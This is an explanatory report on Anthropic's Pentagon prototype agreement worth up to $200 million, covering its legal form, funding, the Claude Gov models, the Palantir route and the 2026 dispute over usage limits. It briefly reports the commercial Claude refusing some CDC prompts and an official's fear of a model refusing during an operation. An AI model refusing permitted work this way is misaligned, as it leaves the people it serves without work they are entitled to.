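# Anthropic's Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million: award, scope, the 2026 deadlock and its end

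## The parties and how Claude came into military use

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models, a two-year agreement to build prototypes for national security work. Anthropic announced it as a "prototype other transaction agreement" under which the government could spend up to $200 million. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had cancelled the agreement by April 2026, after the company refused to lift its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

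Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company released the first version of Claude in March 2023. It is based in San Francisco and is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which means it has shareholders but its board may weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Department, describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company sells Claude to large corporations, government agencies, small businesses and individuals. In April 2026 Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each held at least a tenth of its stock. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, also ran the data centres through which Claude reached government.

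Congress named the buyer the "Department of Defense" in 1949. An executive order of 5 September 2025 introduced the name "Department of War", which both sides use in their court papers. "The Pentagon" and "the Department" refer to the same body. Within it, CDAO is responsible for speeding up the adoption of data, analytics and AI, and can award contracts on its own authority. In July 2025 it used that authority to make four awards at once, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with the same ceiling. CDAO (2025) said the awards were meant to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas".

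### Models, agents and usage policies

Claude is a large language model, a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text which words and ideas tend to go together. It uses those patterns to respond to users' requests, such as for a summary, a translation or computer code. It composes each response by drawing from a range of probable continuations rather than looking up a stored answer or following fixed rules. As Anthropic concedes in its complaint, the same question can therefore produce different answers, and the model can state something false in the same confident tone as something true.

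The "agentic" work that CDAO had in mind involves connecting a model to tools, so that it can search for information, run code or operate other software, and leaving it to plan and carry out a task over many steps. An analyst could ask an agent to find the relevant documents, compare them and file a draft, with little further instruction. In an ordinary chat, the model only writes text and a person decides what to do with it. A chatbot's mistake therefore has no effect until somebody relies on it, whereas an agent may act on a mistake before anyone has reviewed it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided Anthropic's lawsuit, the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed that the risk from a model's skewed or mistaken output rises when it works with little or no human supervision.

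An AI company's usage policy is the part of the contract that sets out what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's general policy forbids, among other things, designing weapons, exploiting weaknesses in computer systems and watching people without their consent. A military customer could do little under these terms, so Anthropic wrote an addendum for government work. The addendum allows customers to analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence, and by January 2026 the terms covering the Department also allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans stayed in place throughout.

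In the commercial version of Claude, two technical protections supplement the policy: training that steers the model away from harmful conduct, and software that detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a much weaker monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot interfere with the model. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Department's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or switch it off after delivery. To change a model, it must train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the Department test before operational use. The district court accordingly described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". If a military user broke it, Anthropic would have no direct way of finding out.

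### Claude's route into defence work

In 2023, Anthropic began seeking the partnerships and approvals that government work requires. In 2024, according to its complaint, it became the first leading AI developer to have a model evaluated in a Top Secret environment, in a project with the Department of Energy, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. Defence and intelligence agencies also began using Claude regularly that year, through two other companies.

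Software on a classified network must run on systems that the government has approved for classified data. Anthropic, a young AI company, had no such system, but Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis firm that works for the defence and intelligence agencies, did. On 7 November 2024 the two companies announced a partnership with AWS that let those agencies use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform, which applies language models to an organisation's own data. Palantir ran the platform in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6. The Department grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Anthropic equates Level 6 with Secret, the tier below Top Secret, in its guidance for public-sector customers.

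Under this arrangement officials could use Claude to process large amounts of data, look for patterns and trends, review documents and help them make decisions under time pressure. The partners stressed that officials would still make the decisions themselves. The announcement gives little evidence of how well Claude did any of this for the military, because its one result came from a commercial customer, an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours.

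The partnership also set the commercial pattern for what followed. Palantir dealt with the government and Anthropic supplied a component, so Anthropic's usage policy reached the Department through the firms that ran the platforms and had agreed to the policy. In April 2025 Anthropic joined Palantir's FedStart programme to bring the Claude application itself to government users.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Palantir's announcement is consistent with that claim but does not confirm it. Palantir's chief technology officer said only that Palantir was the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments, which does not establish whether competitors' models were already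 there.

A model with safeguards for the general public can be a poor fit for official work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic offered security agencies a separate set of models, called Claude Gov. The Department began using them through partners' platforms in March 2025, three months before Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced them on 6 June.

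Anthropic said Claude Gov refuses less often when the material is classified and better understands intelligence and defence documents, languages and dialects that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. Only agencies that work in classified environments may use it. Anthropic offered it to them for work including strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. The announcement contains no test results showing how large the improvements are.

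Anthropic needed a facility clearance before its own staff could take part in classified work, even if Claude was already on an approved system. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the part of the Department that vets contractors, issues these clearances. Anthropic obtained one at Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting, along with clearances for individual employees. The facility clearance allowed the company to support classified national security projects. It concerned the trustworthiness of the firm and its people, and did not by itself authorise any agency to run Claude on its networks. The district court did not say when the Department granted the clearance, but noted that Anthropic's restrictions on military use were in force at the time.

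The approvals for unclassified work came last, about half a year after Claude reached Secret systems through Palantir. An AWS notice of 23 May 2025, *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku alongside two of Meta's Llama models. Bedrock gives AWS customers access to AI models from various developers, and the approval applied to the AWS regions set aside for government. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's common security review for cloud services, and "High" is its strictest grade. Impact Levels 4 and 5 are the Department's grades for sensitive data below the classified tiers.

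On 11 June, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) reported that agencies could now use Claude for the full range of unclassified government work, including work with "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which the government must protect. They could also build agents to process such information. These approvals did not cover classified data.

Accounts differ on who held the approvals. The district court wrote that the Department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, had granted the authorisation to Claude in June 2025. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reported that Amazon had received it. FedScoop's account is more precise, since Anthropic itself tells government customers that FedRAMP and the Impact Levels certify cloud services and that a model is only a component running on them. The approval therefore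 covered only two specific models on Amazon's servers, and Anthropic could say only that newer models, including Claude 4, might be approved later.

By the summer of 2025, the Department could use Claude on both classified and unclassified systems, but it reached the models through Palantir, AWS and other intermediaries. The July award was Anthropic's first direct agreement with CDAO.

### Timeline, July 2025 to October 2026

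- 14 July 2025: CDAO announces the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- September 2025: Anthropic and the Department begin talks about offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's own platform for commercial AI models, and the Department asks for the right to "all lawful uses".
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders officials to write "any lawful use" into the Department's contracts for AI services.
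- 27 February 2026: President Donald Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department. Hegseth directs the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets it exclude a supplier on security grounds.
- 4 March 2026: Anthropic receives the letter confirming the designation, according to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.
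- 22 April 2026: Anthropic tells the appeals court in Washington that Hegseth has cancelled the agreement.
- 27 August and 25 September 2026: The district court in California rules for Anthropic on most of its claims; four weeks later the appeals court upholds a designation that Hegseth had made under a separate statute, a decision covered in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
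- 5 October 2026: The BBC reports that the Department has stopped using Anthropic's products, later than its original target of the end of August, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the story. The Department had been about to move the last of its classified AI work off Claude in September, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

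## How the agreement was awarded and what "up to $200 million" means

When the Department signed its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, it legally committed $1,999,998, about 1% of the $200 million that most news reports mentioned. The rest was spending that the two sides might agree to later. The difference comes partly from the kind of agreement CDAO chose and partly from the terms the government uses to report its contracts.

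### Prototype agreements in law

Federal agencies usually pay outside organisations through contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, each with its own rules. Congress also allows the Department to make other kinds of agreement, known as "other transactions". In *Defence AI*, a trade report on Anthropic's award, Calibre Defence called the prototype version flexible but legally binding, and noted that it is exempt from some of the regulations on traditional contracts. In 2017 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to prefer such transactions, where appropriate, in science, technology and prototyping programmes.

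Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, authorizes their use for prototypes. The secretaries of the military departments, the directors of two research and innovation agencies and any other official whom the Secretary of Defense designates can use this authority. A project must be directly relevant to how well the Department's personnel carry out their missions or to improving its equipment. Since December 2022, the statute's definition of "prototype" has covered proofs of concept, business processes and pilots that apply commercial technology to defence, so an AI company could qualify by adapting a model that it already sold.

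The Department may make such an agreement only when the project meets one of four conditions: a nontraditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part in it; all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors; sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost; or, failing these, the agency's senior procurement executive declares in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

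A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company that has done no defence work under the government's full cost accounting standards for at least a year. Companies of any size can qualify. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award records, lists Anthropic as both a large business and a significant nontraditional participant. The site reports no outside funding for the award, so Anthropic evidently qualified under the first condition.

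Ordinary government purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers how agencies invite and compare offers and which standard clauses go into a contract. Large contractors may also have to follow the cost accounting standards and file a plan for subcontracting to small businesses. Anthropic's award record lists the agreement as exempt from the accounting standards, and the company needed no subcontracting plan. These exemptions spare a young software company much of the expense of becoming a defence contractor, but they also leave the two sides to negotiate many terms that standard clauses would otherwise settle.

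Under the U.S. Code, prototype agreements are still subject to the same federal procurement ethics rules as contracts, including the ban on officials leaking competitors' bids. An agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the company's records. A company that has given no other government body audit access in the previous year is exempt.

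Larger projects also need higher-level approval. If the Department expects a prototype to cost more than $100 million including options, the head of the contracting organisation must find in writing that the project meets one of the four conditions and that this form of agreement is essential to its success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must make a stricter finding, and the congressional defence committees must receive 30 days' notice. An agreement with a $200 million ceiling falls between those thresholds if the Department expects to spend the full amount. The statute therefore did not require CDAO to notify Congress in advance.

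The parent statute for other transactions exempts certain information for five years from public requests for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The contract papers for the 2025 AI awards came out only after a lawsuit. The Intercept, a news site, obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, as it reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

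### Competition and the route to production

For an ordinary contract, an agency buying from one company without competition must cite a legal exception. In the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the daily list that included Anthropic's award, the Defense Logistics Agency cited the statute and regulation that allowed it to buy up to $95 million of support for a laser detection system from a single supplier. For prototypes, Congress requires only that officials use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable".

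That competition can lead to a much larger sale. If the Department chose the participants competitively and they successfully complete the prototype, it may give them a production contract without a new competition, even if the original call for proposals never mentioned production. The follow-on contract can cover making the product, maintaining it or extending its use across the Department. If the contract is expected to cost more than $100 million, one of a few senior officials must determine in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives and notify the congressional defence committees.

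The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists such a case. The Navy's Military Sealift Command awarded Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, a contract worth up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The command held no competition and cited the exception for production after a prototype. It committed $30.4 million immediately, about fifteen times what CDAO committed to Anthropic.

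For a company selling software to an organisation as large as the Department, the chance of a production contract could be worth more than the prototype money. Anthropic did not reach a production contract. In its complaint, it described its work under the agreement as scoping possible uses, with the design of a prototype to follow "eventually".

### The award to Anthropic

The U.S. Department of War announced the award on 14 July 2025 as "a fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", number HQ0883-25-9-0014, "with a value of $200,000,000". Anthropic was to develop prototypes of advanced AI for combat and administrative use, working mainly in the Washington area. The Department committed $1,999,998 from its fiscal 2025 research and development budget and expected the work to finish in July 2026.

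Under a "fixed amount" agreement, the government pays agreed sums for agreed results, whatever the work costs the company, so Anthropic would bear any overrun and keep any saving. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government covers the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. BAE Systems received a contract of this second kind on the same day, for $172 million of engineering work for the Air Force.

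According to HigherGov, CDAO awarded the agreement competitively through a program solicitation, in which an agency publishes the problems it wants solved and invites companies to propose solutions, which may differ widely. This procedure suits a buyer that does not yet know exactly what it needs. HigherGov's record lists the competition as "full & open" but does not give the number of bidders. Many ordinary contract notices do. For instance, the Department reported that four companies had bid to maintain an Air Force base in Oklahoma. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how many AI companies, if any, CDAO turned down.

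The expected completion date in the notice is earlier than the end of the agreement, and the notice gives no reason for the difference. HigherGov lists a term from 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027, which matches the two years Anthropic announced.

OpenAI's award suggests an explanation. The U.S. Department of War had announced that agreement on 16 June 2025, also with an estimated completion date of July 2026. According to HigherGov, OpenAI's agreement originally ran until 15 June 2026, and a later amendment extended it by a year. The July 2026 estimate was therefore roughly right for OpenAI when it was announced.

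The July notices repeat the June wording almost exactly. The June text has "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", while the July versions have "in across warfighting and enterprise domains", which looks like a careless edit. Officials probably reused OpenAI's announcement and left its completion date in place, but they may have expected Anthropic to finish the first $2 million of work by July 2026. Either way, more than a year of the agreement's term remained when Hegseth cancelled it.

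### Ceilings, obligations and options

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, but the government does not promise to spend that much. An obligation is money the government has legally committed. The government pays later, when the company has delivered something it can charge for under the agreement. An option lets the government buy more or extend the contract on terms the two sides have already settled, but the government can also let the option lapse.

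Other awards in the two daily lists show how far these figures can diverge:

| Award | Ceiling or stated value | Obligated at award | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovation of Army buildings | $9,972,000 | $9,972,000 | 100% |
| Anthropic's prototype agreement | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | 1% |
| New avionics for Air Force training aircraft | $2,180,000,000 | $8,774,306 | 0.4% |
| Air Force base operations in Oklahoma (KTH Services) | $419,419,148 | $301,308 | 0.07% |

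The Army knew what building work it wanted and committed the whole price. The Air Force expected to order avionics and maintenance over several years and would commit money with each order. Anthropic's low starting figure was therefore unremarkable. Neither that figure nor the high ceiling shows whether the Department had serious plans for the company.

An option, unlike an order, lets an agency extend a contract without negotiating a new one, because the original already provides for the extension. The July list includes an option that the Defense Logistics Agency used to extend a contract with Stryker, a medical equipment maker, by five years, adding as much as $450 million.

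The ceiling on Anthropic's agreement was $198,000,002 higher than the amount obligated. Spread evenly over two years, the full $200 million would have come to about $274,000 a day, and at that rate the money committed in July would have lasted about a week. The two sides evidently had not planned for spending at that pace from the start.

The award record suggests that the agreement initially had no priced options for the remaining $198 million. Federal award records normally include the price of all options in an agreement's potential value. HigherGov lists the potential value of Anthropic's agreement as $1,999,998, the same as the obligation, and describes it as "100% funded", although the page also reproduces the notice with the $200 million figure. If CDAO filled in the record correctly, the Department and Anthropic would have had to agree on any further work, and its price, in amendments.

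The Intercept reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded version of the contract, numbered P00003, on 6 February 2026. Three weeks later they signed another version, which covered classified networks. The Department could not increase a supplier's contract towards its ceiling without the supplier's agreement, and the supplier had no right to the remaining money until the Department agreed to buy more.

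NBC News reported in July 2025 that each of the four awards had a $2 million floor and a $200 million ceiling, and that the final payout would depend on how each partnership went. The floor is almost exactly the amount initially obligated. A floor is normally the least a company can expect to receive, so by this account Anthropic could count on about $2 million and had to earn anything more through further work.

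### What the Department spent after the award

The public record shows no later obligation or payment to Anthropic under the agreement. The award record lists a total of $2.0 million, but CDAO last changed it on 15 August 2025, a month after the award, so it may omit later spending. In the court papers, Anthropic gave only the $200 million ceiling in its complaint, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California used the phrase "up to $200 million". How much Anthropic had received when Hegseth cancelled the agreement remains unknown.

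The record of OpenAI's agreement is more recent. On 31 March 2026, a month after OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, the Department had obligated only $2.0 million, according to HigherGov. The only recorded change in the agreement's potential value was an increase of one dollar, to $1,999,999. The Department may have paid for the expansion through another contract or recorded the money later. Still, OpenAI, which had accepted the Department's terms, had no visible increase in funding under this agreement nine months after its award. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had received much of its own $200 million by then.

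### The four awards of 2025

CDAO presented all four agreements together on 14 July 2025, a month after OpenAI's was made. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, counted OpenAI's agreement as the first contract of the same effort. The agreements are numbered in sequence and are for the same sum.

| Company | Recipient in the Department's notice | Agreement number | Date of notice | Stated value | Obligated at award |
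|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | 16 June 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| xAI (by inference) | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |

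Together the ceilings came to $800 million and the initial obligations to just under $8 million.

CDAO named four companies, and the Department's notices plainly identify three of them. The notices do not mention the other, xAI, which is Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models. The fourth recipient in the notices was AIQ Phase LLC, which HigherGov places in San Francisco and whose award had the same dates, amount and procedure as Anthropic's. xAI announced its own award on the day of the AIQ Phase notice, as Axios reported in *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). xAI therefore almost certainly contracted through AIQ Phase, although neither the notice nor the award record states the connection.

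Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for generative AI at CDAO, told NBC News that xAI's inclusion "kind of came out of nowhere". He said that planning for the contracts had begun under the Biden administration and that xAI had played no part in it before he left in March 2025.

In September 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, published questions about whether Musk had received "inappropriate or undue consideration" (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Musk had recently worked for the government and, according to her office, had had access to sensitive contracting data.

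Parham's account does not establish that CDAO broke any rule, because he left about four months before the award and xAI could have answered the solicitation in that time. But his account casts some doubt on the award record, which describes full and open competition and doesn't give the number of bidders. Whether the selection was competitive matters because the Department may skip a new competition for production only if it chose the prototype companies competitively.

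Reports also differed on how the four companies would receive work. Washington Technology, in *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), reported that they would compete for task orders, which are individual jobs under a larger contract. The Army announced a contract of that kind in the July list, a $9.8 million award under which two metal-finishing companies "will compete for each order." The AI notices contain no such wording and list a separate agreement for each company, with its own ceiling.

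The contract papers support the second interpretation. The Intercept found four separate agreements that shared some provisions, including one on exchanging information, and found that later versions expanded the list of what the Department was buying. The companies competed for the Department's attention, and good work by one could lead officials to buy less from another. But nothing in the notices or the reported contract terms required Anthropic to compete against the other three for each task.

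### CDAO's reasons for buying from four companies

CDAO described its policy as "commercial-first". Private companies had already built the most advanced AI models, and CDAO wanted their specialists to help apply those models to military problems. The Department would gain experience with the technology, and the companies would learn what national security users needed. Doug Matty, the head of CDAO, said using commercially available products would speed up the adoption of AI in combat, intelligence and administration.

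CDAO also presented the awards as proof that military purchasing could "move at the speed of emerging technology". The prototype agreements were only one part of the policy. CDAO was already giving commands and headquarters staff access to general-purpose models through existing platforms, and was working with the General Services Administration to use the government's combined buying power.

CDAO did not explain why it wanted four companies with identical ceilings. Parallel awards let a buyer in a fast-moving market compare the models on its own problems and avoid depending on one supplier. They also weaken each supplier's bargaining position. In February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the Department "had many other vendors to choose from", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

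### How the ceiling became a sum won

The Department's notices contributed to the confusion over the money. They gave each AI agreement "a value of $200,000,000", without "up to" or "ceiling", and reported the amount obligated three sentences later. In the June list, the Department did use "ceiling" for an avionics contract with an even larger gap between its value and the amount obligated. CDAO and Anthropic both called the $200 million a ceiling in their July announcements.

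A month earlier, journalists had begun to treat the figure as a sum won. Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025) opened by reporting that OpenAI had been "awarded a $200 million contract". When xAI announced its award in July, Axios put "$200 million contract" in the headline but qualified it as "up to $200 million" in the first sentence. In Fortune, the headline of *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) described Musk's company as "celebrating a $200M Pentagon contract".

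The four companies' ceilings added up to $800 million, almost all of which the Department was free to leave unspent. It had committed about $8 million when Task & Purpose, a military news site, mistook the combined ceiling for planned spending and reported that the Pentagon was "going to spend almost $1 billion" on the companies' AI.

The shorthand also appeared in coverage of the dispute. Fortune (2026) wrote in March that the Trump administration "didn't just cancel a $200 million contract" when it ordered agencies to stop using Claude. This suggests that Anthropic lost $200 million of agreed business, but the documented commitment was about $2 million. The company would have needed further agreements with the Department to earn most of the rest.

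## What work the agreement covered and what ran under other contracts

Under its agreement with CDAO, Anthropic was to find military and administrative tasks that suited Claude and build prototypes for them. Officials who were already using Claude on classified networks got it through other companies, mainly Palantir, under separate contracts. News coverage often treated the two arrangements as one, especially after reports that US forces had used Claude in an operation in Venezuela in January 2026.

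### The stated work

The U.S. Department of War described the work in one sentence of its contract notice, which said Anthropic would develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains". These prototypes are trial versions of tools based on the most advanced models. Warfighting covers military operations and their planning, and enterprise covers the office work of a very large organisation. The notice gives no examples, but a warfighting prototype might, for example, compare reports of ship movements and draft options for a commander's staff, while an enterprise prototype might check suppliers' invoices against their contracts.

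Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that CDAO had not specified the intended mission areas, although the office had previously said it wanted AI for both back-office processes and purely military functions. A month earlier, when CDAO made its matching award to OpenAI, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that the purpose was to "increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies".

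Anthropic's July 2025 announcement was more specific. The company's main task was to work out with the Department where AI would help most, and then to develop "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which changes how the model responds. For example, a model fine-tuned on years of aircraft maintenance records, including the faults that mechanics eventually found, could learn the mechanics' abbreviations and suggest likely faults from a new entry. An ordinary model could also read such records each time somebody supplied them, but it would retain nothing from them afterwards.

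Anthropic also agreed to help defence experts anticipate and reduce the danger from adversaries' use of AI. It offered its experience in forecasting risks but did not describe a method. Such a project might, for example, test how much help a model gives to someone trying to break into a military network, estimate when adversaries will have better models, and recommend defences before then.

The two sides would exchange technical insights, performance data and user feedback. For example, the Department might report that a prototype summarised certain documents badly, and Anthropic could correct the problem in the next version. Anthropic depended on such reports because it could not see the Department's prompts.

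CDAO also wanted "agentic" workflows from all four companies. For example, an agent might receive a unit's request for spare parts, check stock at several depots, arrange transport and prepare the order for an officer to approve. Breaking Defense reported that the Department had already tried agents on staff work. The Department severely restricted, but did not prohibit, projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation.

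### Known results

No finished prototype is publicly known. Anthropic's complaint, filed on 9 March 2026, almost eight months after the award, described only scoping work. The Department had told the company that Claude was the best solution for some of the proposals, which the complaint does not identify. Anthropic had good reason to show the court how useful it had been, so it would probably have mentioned a completed prototype unless the work was classified.

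Two days earlier, Metz (2026) gave a different account in the New York Times. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* said that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology "to analyze imagery and other intelligence data" under the $200 million pilot programme, separately from the Palantir partnership. That would go well beyond scoping, though both accounts could be right if the Department was trying Claude on real intelligence data to judge what it could do. But Metz named no source for this point, and he may have credited the pilot with some of the work done on Palantir's platforms, where defence and intelligence agencies were also using Claude to analyse data. Anthropic's account is the better evidence of how far the work had got, because Anthropic was a party to the agreement and described it in a court filing.

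The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the agreement's purpose more broadly, as "to integrate and optimize AI capabilities across DoW". The phrase comes from a list of Anthropic's past dealings with the government, and the court reported no results.

Much of the information that would show what work the agreement covered is unpublished. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained are heavily redacted. Neither Anthropic nor the Department has released a list of the uses they considered, the results the Department agreed to pay fixed sums for, or measurements of how well Claude performed. Neither has said whether Anthropic fine-tuned a model on Department data under the agreement. Anthropic's complaint mentions a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", but this is probably Claude Gov, which the Department had begun using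 four months before the award.

### The other routes to Claude

Everyday access to AI models was separate from the prototype awards. The existing platforms CDAO named in July 2025 included an Army workspace built on the commercial AI platform Ask Sage and two of the Department's own data systems, Advana and the Maven Smart System. CDAO did not say which of these offered Claude.

Apart from the prototype agreement, Anthropic supplied Claude to the government, or tried to, through four main arrangements:

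| Route | Contracting parties | Terms on use |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO prototype agreement | CDAO and Anthropic | Anthropic's usage policy, by the company's account; the full text is unpublished |
| Platforms on classified networks | The Department and Palantir; Palantir and Anthropic | Anthropic's usage policy in its defence version, which the platform companies accepted |
| GenAI.mil | The Department and Anthropic, in negotiation only | Never settled |
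| Government-wide offer of August 2025 | The General Services Administration and Anthropic; agencies then placed orders | The terms of that agreement, with a usage policy by Anthropic's account |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Not stated in Anthropic's announcements | Unpublished |

Palantir was the prime contractor on the classified networks, meaning it held the contract with the Department. The district court found that Anthropic's role in deploying models on the Department's systems ended once it had provided the model to the Department or to a primary contractor. Other defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used it to help make them.

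Since the usage policy applied to the Department only through the platform companies, Anthropic's rights over military use on Palantir's platforms depended on its contract with Palantir. If a user broke the policy, Anthropic would presumably have had to raise it with Palantir first.

Claude was on classified networks before the CDAO award, so the agreement does not explain its presence there. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025) lists no subcontracts under the agreement, so Palantir does not appear to have been working under it as of August 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI had matching agreements, but in February 2026 the Department was using their models only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Metz attributed Anthropic's lead over them to its partnership with Palantir.

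That partnership continued, at least for a time, after the break between Anthropic and the Department. On 12 March 2026, two weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said, "Our products are integrated with Anthropic". He expected to add other companies' models, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

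Anthropic called the contract under discussion for GenAI.mil an "additional agreement", so the prototype agreement evidently did not cover that deployment. The talks stalled over the Department's demand for "all lawful uses". The Department later extended this demand to every deployment of Claude, so the dispute also affected the terms on which Palantir supplied the model.

The General Services Administration (GSA) made a separate deal with Anthropic in August 2025. Each participating agency could get Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government for up to a year for $1, with technical support (GSA, 2025). The offer was for civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts, with the possibility of including other federal agencies. Executive agencies could order through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Congress and the courts had to use their own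 purchasing channels, but on the terms of the GSA agreement.

Neither GSA nor Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) set out any limits on use. But Anthropic later said in its appeal brief that it had never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. GSA terminated the deal on 27 February 2026, the day of Trump's order.

The product names are easy to confuse. The district court wrote that the GSA deal would deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government, but GSA and Anthropic both identified the product as Claude for Government, which is for sensitive but unclassified work.

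Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, belongs to the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. In the week before the CDAO award, Anthropic announced that the laboratory would make Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff for research in nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science. By 12 August, Anthropic was reporting that 10,000 scientists and researchers there "use Claude daily". This is a much stronger claim than saying they had access, and Anthropic published no usage figures to support it.

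After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic "stop-work" orders. The agency therefore probably had at least one direct agreement with the company. The district court did not say whether the orders concerned Livermore.

### The Venezuela operation

In early January 2026, US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid that involved gunfire. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 13 February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the story in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Axios also had two sources for Claude's use, according to a report reposted as *Pentagon's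 use of Claude during Maduro raid*.

Claude's role in the operation is unclear and could have been anything from summarising documents beforehand to helping staff during the raid. According to the Journal's report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, the military might also have used other AI tools. Anthropic would not confirm that Claude was involved, saying in a statement carried by WRGA News, a local outlet, that it could not comment on the use of Claude "or any other AI model" in any specific operation.

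A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid, and that the question was asked "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove". Anthropic's spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Department, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

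That exception leaves room for some conversation with Palantir. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Anthropic had described the inquiry as routine, while Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. The two sides may have disagreed more about the tone and purpose of the contact than about whether it took place. Anthropic could not see how the Department used its models, so an executive would have had to ask someone to find out.

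Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering, explained his alarm on a podcast in March. He had wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and put troops at risk. He took the matter to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how heavily they might depend on a single supplier. Michael was worried about a future operation, and Ma's account of the interview contains no claim that Claude had failed or refused a request in Venezuela.

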